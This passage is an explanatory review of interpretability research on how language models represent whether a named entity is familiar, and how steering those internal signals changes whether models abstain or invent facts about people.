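# How language models represent whether an entity is real, and why it matters for false claims about people

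## What it means for a model to recognise a name

A large language model is a computer program trained first to predict the next word across a very large collection of documents, and then to answer questions and hold a conversation. It can often write an accurate short biography of a well-known person, but it can also hallucinate, meaning it produces fluent text that is false or has no support in its training or the user's question. Some hallucinations are about real people, a few of whom have sued.

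Researchers call a named person, place, organisation or work an entity. In several families of models, they have found internal activity that differs between entities the model recognises and entities it does not. This familiarity signal influences whether a model answers a question or abstains, meaning it declines because it lacks knowledge, not because the request is harmful. When a model invents a crime for a real person, the signal might reveal that the claim is a guess. Whether it does depends on what the signal measures, which in turn depends on how a model gets from a name to a fact.

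### From a name to an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes four tokens: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. The two models in their study, GPT-2 and GPT-J, have 48 and 28 layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It adds two updates to it:

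$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, because every layer reads from it and adds to it. The update $a$ comes from attention heads, the only parts of the model that move information between tokens, always from earlier tokens to later ones. The update $m$ comes from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes one token at a time and adds information that its weights associate with patterns in that token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2.

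*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which the text mentions Michael Jordan and the next word should be "basketball". An attention head copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP at that position combines the two and adds "basketball", and another attention head carries the result to the end of the sentence. The last token of a name matters so much because it is the first position where the model has access to the whole name.

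Geva and colleagues worked out how models generally recall facts about an entity by disrupting parts of the computation and checking what failed. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. The process they found is usually summarised in three steps.

1. Early layers enrich the last token of the name. When the researchers translated that token's vector directly into vocabulary words, Joe Montana's gave "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired", among others. In the later layers, close to half of the top fifty words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject. Switching off a run of early MLPs in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.
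2. Attention in the middle layers carries information about the subject to the answer position, the last token of the prompt. Blocking that traffic lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.
3. Upper layers read out the answer. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update at the answer position had the eventual answer as its top word. In the name's own vector that word had ranked around 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting one attribute from many and not just copying the most prominent.

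This division follows *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Geva and colleagues use a slightly different division, which counts the arrival of the relation ("is owned by") at the answer position as a separate step and combines carrying and reading out into one.

Later work supports the general account but complicates the details. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a similar circuit in Google's Gemma 2 models. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that a name must pass through before the model can produce a given fact. On average, the name's vector was ready after passing through about five of 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B and about eight of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The necessary layers were often not adjacent,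 and about four in five facts had a second, longer route that also worked. Hochman and colleagues call the popular view that facts sit in particular MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". Where recall happens also seems to vary by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) places it more in attention than in MLPs for models based on Qwen.

The finding that matters most here still holds. Facts about a familiar name build up at the name itself, before the model has produced any of its answer. Geva and colleagues kept only correct answers, so they could not show what happens when the model has no facts to retrieve. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) partly fills this gap by comparing real names with invented names of the same token length, deep inside a model. Tesla's name brought up alternating current, Curie's radioactivity and Newton's gravity. The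 invented names brought up fragments of themselves and junk. The model's next-word predictions were also more spread out for made-up inventors than for real ones.

Saying that a model recognises a name can mean only that the name triggers the retrieval of stored associations. Ferrando and colleagues made this testable by counting an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They excluded entities that fell in between. They concede that the labels are rough, since a model can guess an attribute correctly, or fail on the tested attributes while knowing others.

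### Four questions about one name

Whether a model recognises a name is easy to confuse with whether the entity exists, whether the model holds the particular fact a user asks for, and whether its answer is true. Four kinds of name show the differences.

| Name | Does the entity exist? | Does the model recognise the name? | Does it hold the fact asked for? | Is its answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
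| Famous living person (Robert Lewandowski, footballer) | Yes | Yes | Often | Often, but with possible inventions |
| Private citizen | Yes | Usually not | Rarely | Only by luck, if it answers |
| Famous fictional character (Harry Potter) | No | Yes | Often, as a fact about the story | True of the story, false as a report about the world |
| Fabricated name ("Roman Lewandowicz") | No | No | There is no such fact | No, if it supplies a biography |

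A familiarity signal cannot show whether someone exists, because a private citizen is real but unfamiliar, while Harry Potter is familiar but fictional. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested how Bielik, a family of Polish models, handles real but unfamiliar names. It compared famous names, obscure real ones such as lower-league athletes and small villages, and fabricated ones that researchers had made up to sound Polish. The models' internal activity separated famous names from obscure real ones about as well as it separated famous names from fabricated ones, so whether an obscure name was real made very little difference to this signal.

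A model can report separately on whether an entity exists, at least for famous cases. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, gave models prompts of the form "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings. Qwen3-14B gave "real" a probability of 1% for Harry Potter. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used much the same wording on pairs matched by type, such as a real river and a fictional one, and the models gave "real" a probability of about 95% for the real entities. However, the real entities that Nutter and colleagues mention are Princess Diana, Anthropic and penicillin. A model that classifies Princess Diana correctly may have no basis for judging whether a particular dentist in Leeds is real. The judgement is also easy to damage. After researchers fine-tuned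 Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about other matters, its probability that Harry Potter is real rose to 55%.

A model that recognises a name may still lack the fact a user wants. Researchers at Anthropic, writing in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy did not write. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined to name any. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise people, avoids narrow questions because a model may recognise someone through one fact and be unable to recall another. Its prompts also add a clause with the person's role, affiliation and field, because many people share a name. This clause matters for private citizens because a name shared with a celebrity could trigger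 the model's associations with the celebrity. The model would then recognise the name but have no information about the private citizen.

Even when a model has stored a lot of information about someone, its answer can be false. When the smaller Bielik models failed on famous athletes, they mostly identified the person correctly but added false details, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. A true answer also does not prove that the model had stored the fact. It could have guessed an athlete's sport, for example, because there are only a limited number of sports.

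### Why models guess, and why they sometimes abstain

Training on next-word prediction rewards plausible continuations and offers no natural way to decline to answer. After "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the likely next word in ordinary text is the name of a sport, whether or not a Michael Batkin appeared in the model's training data. When Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku simply continue the text, it supplied "pickleball". Later training for conversation rewards the model for admitting ignorance, and in its usual role as an assistant, the same model replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. A statistical argument also suggests that some guessing is hard to train away.

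Developers therefore have to add abstention, because the familiarity signal does not automatically produce it. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers from four Bielik models to questions about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or fabricated names. The models declined to answer twice and hedged once. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, Anthropic describes its anti-hallucination training as relatively successful but imperfect. It attributes some failures to a model recognising a name but having no other information about the person.

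### Tools for reading and changing the signal

Most of the evidence comes from three techniques and one score. The techniques all work on activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations, though the model may not use that property to produce its output. Nutter and colleagues trained a probe on unrelated true and false statements, then applied it to statements that something exists. On unmodified Qwen3-14B, it gave real entities an average 76% chance of being real and made-up ones 45%. That gap of about 30 percentage points is much narrower than the 87-point gap between the same two groups when the model completed the "real or fictional" sentence. A probe and a model's own answer can therefore give different impressions of what the model has stored.

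A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength on a given token, a latent. Many latents have a meaning that people can interpret, and researchers don't have to choose that meaning beforehand, as they do when they train a probe to detect a specific property. Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs to look for latents that are active on known entities but not on unknown ones, and for latents that do the opposite.

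Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations and seeing how its behaviour changes. Researchers use it to test whether a signal affects behaviour or only accompanies it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered Google's Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" made the model decline all questions about well-known entities, up from 24%. Pushing the other way made it decline none of the questions about unknown entities, down from 73%, so it answered questions it lacked the knowledge to answer.

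The score is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.95 means that, given a random famous name and a random fabricated one, the detector gives the famous name the higher familiarity score 95% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. On the Bielik models, Brzezinka's simplest measures scored 0.95 to 1.00 for famous against fabricated names and 0.96 to 1.00 for famous against obscure real ones. A high AUROC does not show what the detector is responding to. The number of tokens in an athlete's name alone separated famous from fabricated names with an AUROC of up to 0.68, which is why careful studies match names for length.

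How well a detector works also depends on which two groups it has to separate. Cheang and colleagues sorted false answers by how strongly they depended on the name in the question. If a model says Brenda Johnston was born in Portland but has nothing stored about any Brenda Johnston, the answer is an unassociated hallucination. If it says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city often mentioned in text about him, the answer is an associated hallucination, which is false but comes from a strong learned link. On Llama 3, existing detectors told unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. For associated hallucinations the range was 0.48 to 0.69, and the low end is no better than chance. An invented crime could be of either kind. A model might accuse a private citizen of theft because it has nothing stored under the name, or accuse a crime reporter of murder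 because the reporter's name so often appears beside murders. The second claim is much less likely to look like a guess in the model's internal states.

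## Experiments that switch entity recognition on and off

To find out whether recognition affects a model's answers, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether its answers change. Ferrando and colleagues did this in a November 2024 study, which was later presented at the ICLR machine learning conference. Much of the subsequent work on familiarity signals builds on it. They mainly studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model with 26 layers and about two billion parameters.

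### Finding the latents

The researchers took entity names from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. They collected 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs, along with facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. The model then completed sentences like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and software compared its answers with the database, allowing for small differences in spelling. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two answers right, and as unknown if it got none right. A real but minor player therefore usually counted as unknown, while an unfamiliar song could count as known if the model happened to guess two facts, such as its genre and year.

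Google had already trained a sparse autoencoder for every layer of the model. Each one approximates the residual stream vector $x$ like this:

$$\mathrm{SAE}(x) = a(x)\,W_{\mathrm{dec}} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, $a(x)$ lists how much of each direction is in $x$, and $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant offset. A latent is active when its entry in $a(x)$ is above zero. Training favours accurate reconstructions but penalises every active latent, so most entries are zero.

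The researchers recorded these activations at the last token of each name. For every latent, they computed the share of known entities on which it was active, $f^{\text{known}}$, and the share of unknown entities on which it was active, $f^{\text{unknown}}$. The separation score is the difference:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

In a made-up example, a latent active on 92 of 100 known players and 5 of 100 unknown ones scores 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87. A latent active equally often in both groups scores 0. Swapping the two terms gives the score for detecting unknown entities.

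The researchers scored each latent on all four entity types and ranked it by its lowest score, because a latent that scores high on players alone might only represent basketball stardom. For example, a latent that scored 0.90 on players, 0.85 on films, 0.80 on cities and 0.10 on songs would have a higher average than one that scored 0.60 on all four. The second would still rank higher because its lowest score is 0.60 rather than 0.10, and it is the better candidate for a general signal of recognition. The researchers also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text.

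Separation scores in Gemma 2 2B rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The best known-entity latent overall was at layer 13, and the best unknown-entity latent was at layer 15. The known-entity latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity latent on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". "Michael Joordan" presumably means the same man, so the latents respond to the name as written, and a typo in a question about a celebrity may be enough to make the name register as unknown.

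Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested both latents on 800 entities that had not been used to choose them. The known latent had an AUROC of 0.87 and the unknown latent 0.75. Both therefore separate known from unknown entities, but far from perfectly, especially the unknown latent.

Ferrando and colleagues' own check supports the same conclusion. They tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, which the models should not have been able to recognise.

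| Model | Unknown latent active | Known latent active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |

The known latent in Gemma 2 2B stayed off for nearly all the songs, as it should. But the unknown latent was active on only about half, so at least 41% of the songs activated neither latent. New songs often reuse old titles and common phrases, and the researchers acknowledge that some titles may have appeared in the training data. Still, an inactive unknown latent is poor evidence that a model recognises a name.

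The researchers also checked whether the latents were only tracking how predictable each token was, since the tokens of a famous name are easier to predict from one another. Across a large sample of web text, the correlation between latent activity and token probability was never above 0.07. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in Gemma 2 2B the latents were active on only about one token in 200, and a signal that rare can't correlate strongly with anything measured on every token. The tokens that activated the unknown latents did tend to be somewhat less predictable than average.

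### Pushing the model towards abstaining or guessing

The latents came from the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which only continues text. The steering experiments used the chat version, which Google had trained partly on examples that encourage it to decline when it lacks knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. While the model processed each question, they added a latent's direction $d$ to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message:

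$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Without steering, the model abstained on some questions of every type. Adding the unknown direction raised abstention to nearly 100%, and adding the known direction lowered it slightly. In one example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up an answer with the known direction added. Adding the unknown direction made the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player.

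A third experiment removed a direction instead of adding one. Weight orthogonalisation edits every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream so that its output no longer has any component along $d$, which here has length 1:

$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

For example, if $d = (1, 0)$, removing the part of the row $(3, 4)$ that lies along $d$ leaves $(0, 4)$. After the researchers removed the unknown direction from Gemma 2 2B in this way, the model abstained much less often.

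The removal result is stronger evidence than the steering result. Adding a direction shows that the model is sensitive to it, whereas a change after removal shows that the model used it for something. But the edit applies to every layer and every token, including those where the model is already generating its reply, so the result doesn't establish that recognizing the name was what mattered.

The main weakness of the steering experiments is the strength of the steering. Ferrando and colleagues chose values of $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the vector they were adding to. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a write-up of SAE steering in a Llama model, reports that the best strength was about half of a layer's typical activation, within a narrow range. Ferrando and colleagues also tried a wider range of $\alpha$ on a question about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown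 to the model. With no steering, the answer was Berlin. At 200, the reply was that the model had no access to real-time information, and at 400, that it could find nothing about him. At 500, the reply described him as a professional soccer player. From 700 upwards, most replies began with stray characters or changed his surname.

Ferrando and colleagues counted abstentions by searching for stock phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information", which also inflated the effect. Che and Li repeated the steering with $\alpha = 400$ on 400 questions and measured 92% abstention with the same phrase matching. They then had an OpenAI model classify the replies, counting any reply that gave an answer as a non-abstention, even if it also expressed doubt. The effect was still very large by this measure, with abstention rising from 33% to 79%.

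Directions found in the base model also control the chat model, which Ferrando and colleagues take as a sign that chat training reuses a distinction the base model already makes. Separating familiar from unfamiliar names helps a model predict text, because what follows a famous name is much more specific. Chat training would then only have to connect this distinction to the wording of an abstention.

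Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, which compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They used the weights that turn the final vector into words to build one direction for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and another for refusals. The angle between the two directions was almost identical in both versions. However, real entities lay further towards the cautious end than fake ones in the base model, and this order was reversed in the chat model. Chat training seems to have changed the activations but not the output weights, though these directions are not the SAE directions that Ferrando and colleagues used.

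The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B both abstained more when pushed along the unknown direction, but pushing Llama along the known direction did not make it abstain less. All three models are much smaller than current commercial systems, which may handle familiarity differently. However, Anthropic's researchers later traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

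### What the latents change inside the model

Recall depends on attention heads that carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues identified two such heads in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 18 and 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, their outputs corresponded to words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA". Both heads paid more attention to the last token of a name for known entities than for unknown ones.

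How much attention a token receives depends partly on its own vector, so steering at the name should change how much attention the name receives. Adding the unknown direction reduced these heads' attention to the name, even when the name was famous, and adding the known direction increased it. These effects appeared at $\alpha = 100$, which is much weaker steering than the abstention experiments needed.

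The researchers compared each change with the effect of ten random latents. The known latent increased attention significantly more than all ten random latents in both Gemma models and more than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown latent reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown latent in Gemma 2 9B had a significantly larger effect than nine of the ten, so testing only the top latent may understate the effect in that model.

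This suggests how an invented biography could arise. If the heads attend little to an unfamiliar name, little information about that person reaches the end of the prompt, and the model has to complete the sentence from what is typical of players or songs. Low attention might also help trigger an abstention in the chat model, but the experiments don't establish that link because they measured attention and abstention separately.

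The researchers also asked Gemma 2 2B directly whether it knew an entity. They used the question "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", varying the entity type and name, and compared the scores the model gave to "Yes" and "No". It favoured "Yes" even for entities it did not know. Adding the unknown direction to questions about known entities weakened that preference, and adding the known direction to questions about unknown entities strengthened it slightly. So the latents have some influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge, but its bias towards "Yes" makes those answers a poor guide to whether it recognises someone.

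Recognizing an entity also doesn't ensure that the model will answer a particular question about it correctly. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for other latents that could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. They used the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model because no SAEs were available for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They excluded questions on which the model abstained, then compared each latent's activity before correct and wrong answers, at the token just before the reply begins.

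The best latent separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire remained under investigation. It seems to represent something like "this has not been established", which is closer to what a person falsely accused by a chatbot would want to know. But it would rank a correct answer as more doubtful than a wrong one about a quarter of the time. The test also covered only films, cities and songs, and no people, because it left out basketball players after the model declined nearly all the questions about them.

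### The same latents at normal strength

Steering a latent far beyond its normal range can change a model's behaviour through mechanisms the model never normally uses. Che and Li tested this on the same two latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Across 400 new questions about unknown entities, the unknown latent had a typical value of about 5 and never exceeded 32. Ferrando and colleagues had steered it to about 118.

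Che and Li then set the latent to chosen values only at the last token of the name. A value of 15.5, near the top of the normal range, raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. A value of 118 raised it by 12 points, far less than the 46 points they got from the original method at a similar value. The original method also edited the tokens after the name, so much of its effect probably came from edits made just before the model started to answer.

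The next test swapped the latents' normal values between questions. It matched 148 questions about known entities with questions of the same type about unknown ones. The model abstained about 28 percentage points more often on the questions about unknown entities. If a latent carries the model's decision, copying its value from an unknown name to a known one should make the model abstain more. Copying the unknown latent's value reproduced 12% of the gap, and copying the known latent's value reproduced 5%. Copying values from known names to unknown ones removed 7% of the gap for the unknown latent and 20% for the known latent. None of these four effects was clearly different from zero.

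Another test used two names for the same thing. The model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when they used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream vector at the name token from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of that difference, but copying only the known latent's value recovered none of it.

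Che and Li also tried a broader direction, the difference between the average vector for known names and the average for unknown ones. Swapping values along it worked better, but in opposite ways in two models:

| Direction or latent | Share of the gap reproduced by copying it in | Share removed by taking it out |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown latent, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known latent, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
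| Average difference, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

In Llama, the normal difference in familiarity is almost enough to produce the difference in abstention, but removing it at the name has little effect on abstention. This may be because other parts of the model carry the same information and make up for the loss.

These results don't overturn the orthogonalisation experiment, because Che and Li edited a single token in a single layer. In their own comparison case, removing a general refusal direction at one token reduced refusals by only 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token reduced them by 45. The safest reading is that familiarity influences abstention in Gemma 2 2B through many components, and that the two published latents indicate familiarity well but have only a weak effect on abstention at normal strength.

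*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives another reason not to infer too much from successful steering. Kazei found three directions in Qwen3-1.7B for turning confident wrong answers into abstentions, one from a probe, one from an SAE and one from direct optimisation. They pointed 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet a moderate push along any of them made most wrong answers begin like an abstention. Only about a third of those replies were real abstentions, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without changing its activations, produced real abstentions at the same rate.

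In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the replies became full abstentions when the push was larger than the vector itself, but only 30–40% did when it was smaller. The original study may therefore have needed its very strong steering to produce near-total abstention. Kazei also found that pushing Qwen the other way turned most abstentions into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. The direction seems to control how the reply starts without affecting the model's stored facts.

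### Replications in other models and languages

Other groups have mostly confirmed that internal activity separates known from unknown entities, but they disagree about whether changing a single latent has any effect. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder report the more hopeful result. They built a dataset to isolate invented facts about unknown entities, extracted sparse directions associated with inventing such facts, and found that steering along those directions changed the model's behaviour with little disruption.

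In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The best latent was again near the middle of the network, at layer 31, and separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81. But steering with it did not make the model abstain more appropriately.

Vicentino then switched off 200 latents at once, which made hallucination worse. When another model graded the answers, wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to none. Before grading, the edit could easily have been mistaken for a success, because it had a far larger effect than switching off 200 random latents. Correct answers were rare even before the edit, so this setup could not have shown much improvement or harm to what the model got right.

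Galeone and colleagues reached a similar result on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Their test set had 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. One SAE latent at layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. Amplifying this latent up to 50-fold did not change how often the model abstained, but the model gave two fewer correct answers about real entities.

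Galeone and colleagues' explanation is that detecting a fake name and declining to answer lie along different directions. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.12, and it was between 0.13 and 0.20 in three other models. The angle can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 1B had the same geometry and declined every question about a fake entity. Recognition must lead to abstention in that model through some mechanism that these directions don't capture. Galeone and colleagues accept this and say that the angle does not predict whether steering will work. The samples are small, and many of the invented names look invented, which makes perfect detection less impressive.

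Steering by familiarity may still work even when steering with a single SAE latent fails. Brzezinka made Gemma-4-12B abstain more or less often by using a familiarity direction that did not come from an SAE.

The original study used English prompts. Evidence from other languages comes mainly from probes, which can show that a signal exists but not that these particular latents exist. In the Polish Bielik models, Brzezinka found that a probe trained on one type of entity usually worked on others, with average AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. The large drops involved cities, whose questions began with "what" instead of "who". Giving the questions about cities and writers the same neutral opening restored nearly perfect transfer to cities, so a change in wording can look like a failure to generalise.

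*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of languages with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Some questions were about entities that do not exist, and others had false premises, such as asking when Google released ChatGPT. Probes transferred best between languages in the middle and upper-middle layers, roughly where Ferrando and colleagues found their best latents. But transfer was uneven. Even in the best layer, a probe trained on English questions dropped from 89% accuracy to 79% on Khmer. Only part of this work concerns recognition, because a false premise about a famous company is a different problem from an unfamiliar name.

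### Doubts about SAE latents as units of analysis

The "unknown-entity latent" is an entry in one dictionary that Google trained, so its name doesn't establish that the model has a single component for the job. Another dictionary might not contain it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents appeared in both dictionaries. They recommend treating an SAE's latents as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a list of the features the model uses.

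*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes this less alarming. The latents that reappear from one training run to the next carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones have little effect individually, and many respond to rare surface patterns. They also seem to come from small groups of directions that every SAE finds but splits into different latents. If such a group represents familiarity, any one latent would capture only part of it, which would fit the weak results from swapping single latents. Retraining the Gemma SAEs would directly test whether the two latents reappear.

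A harder criticism is that good scores may not require a well-trained dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built SAEs with some parts fixed at random values. These did about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on finding known concepts with a few latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on causal edits (0.73 against 0.72). Ferrando and colleagues searched every latent in every layer for the best separator, and a search that large might find a decent separator even in a partly random dictionary. The two latents' good performance on held-out entities shows that they are not flukes of the sample, but it doesn't establish that the model treats either of them as a unit.

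A latent that is easy to interpret may still be a poor one to steer with. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs on three models, including Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and found a rank correlation of only about 0.3 between an SAE's interpretability and its usefulness for steering.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for, though they accept that SAEs may do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The search for known and unknown latents mostly involved a concept chosen in advance, since the researchers started with labelled entities. On that task, Vicentino found that an ordinary probe scored 0.89 and the best latent 0.81, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. The uncertainty latent is closer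 to the discovery of an unexpected concept. The researchers were looking for a predictor of wrong answers, and the text that activated the latent suggested a concept they had not specified in advance.

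## Tracing the circuits that decide between answering and abstaining

Steering experiments show that a familiarity signal can change whether a model abstains, but not how the signal gets from a name to the first word of the reply. Two groups have tried to trace that route, and they reached different conclusions about why models make things up. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers followed individual prompts through one of the company's commercial models. In 2026, a group based mainly at RMIT University in Melbourne measured the competition between answering and abstaining in ten open models.

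### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to one word of the output. To draw one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a stand-in for the model's MLPs, which they call a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute, so it can show how one direction leads to another. The researchers call each direction a feature, and they draw a link from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ with the weight

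$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active $s$ is on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection. For example, if a feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of −0.5, it contributes −1, so it inhibits $t$. If the sum of the contributions to $t$ exceeds a threshold, that sum is $t$'s activity. The full graph can have millions of links, so software removes the unimportant ones, and the researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.

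*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, using a dictionary of 30 million features. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones inside the real model, it answered "Sacramento". They needed this experiment because the graph describes the stand-in, which could reach the same answer as the real model by a different route.

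An attribution graph takes the model's attention as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ferrando and colleagues found that their known and unknown latents changed how much attention a name receives, and the graph would miss that effect.

The graph also shows only active features. If recognising Michael Jordan switches off features that would otherwise make the model abstain, those features won't appear in the graph for a prompt about Jordan. To find such features, Ameisen and colleagues compared a prompt about a known entity with one about an unknown entity and followed the features that were active in at least one of them.

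### Abstaining by default

The unknown entity was Michael Batkin. In its usual role as an assistant, Claude 3.5 Haiku had begun its reply with an apology and declined to name his sport. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced the first word of that reply.

The graph had two competing pathways. Features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushed it more strongly towards "I apologize". The "can't answer" features are also active in other text when the assistant questions a user's premise or says that it has too little information to respond.

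The "can't answer" features had two main sources of input. One was a set of features that are active in conversations between a user and the assistant on any topic. Lindsey and colleagues infer that by default the model assumes it can't answer a question. The other was a group of "unfamiliar name" features, which were activated by the words "Michael" and "Batkin" and by a general feature for first names. The model therefore also seems to treat a name as unfamiliar until something shows otherwise.

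When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. Those were either off or weaker than for Batkin. The word "basketball" came partly from the Jordan features and partly from a general pathway for naming a sport.

A familiar name therefore brings up facts and, separately, removes an obstacle to answering. Nothing in the circuit guarantees that the two happen together, so a name could remove the obstacle without bringing up the fact the user asked for.

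The researchers tested the circuit by changing features in the real model. When they activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features during the Batkin question, the model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Anthropic's summary for general readers reports that turning down the "unfamiliar name" or "can't answer" features also made the model say, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess. Turning down the "known answer" features during the Jordan question sometimes made the model express doubt in odd one-word replies, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", although it could easily have answered.

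### A familiar name without the right fact

The interventions made the model hallucinate artificially. To explain a hallucination that occurred naturally, Lindsey and colleagues also traced the model's replies about papers by Josh Batson and Andrej Karpathy.

The model had declined to name a paper by Batson, one of the study's authors, and the circuit looked much like the one for Batkin. The "can't answer" features were active, two features for unknown names helped activate them, and none of the "known answer" features found earlier were active. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, the model invented a paper, and stronger activation had a stronger effect.

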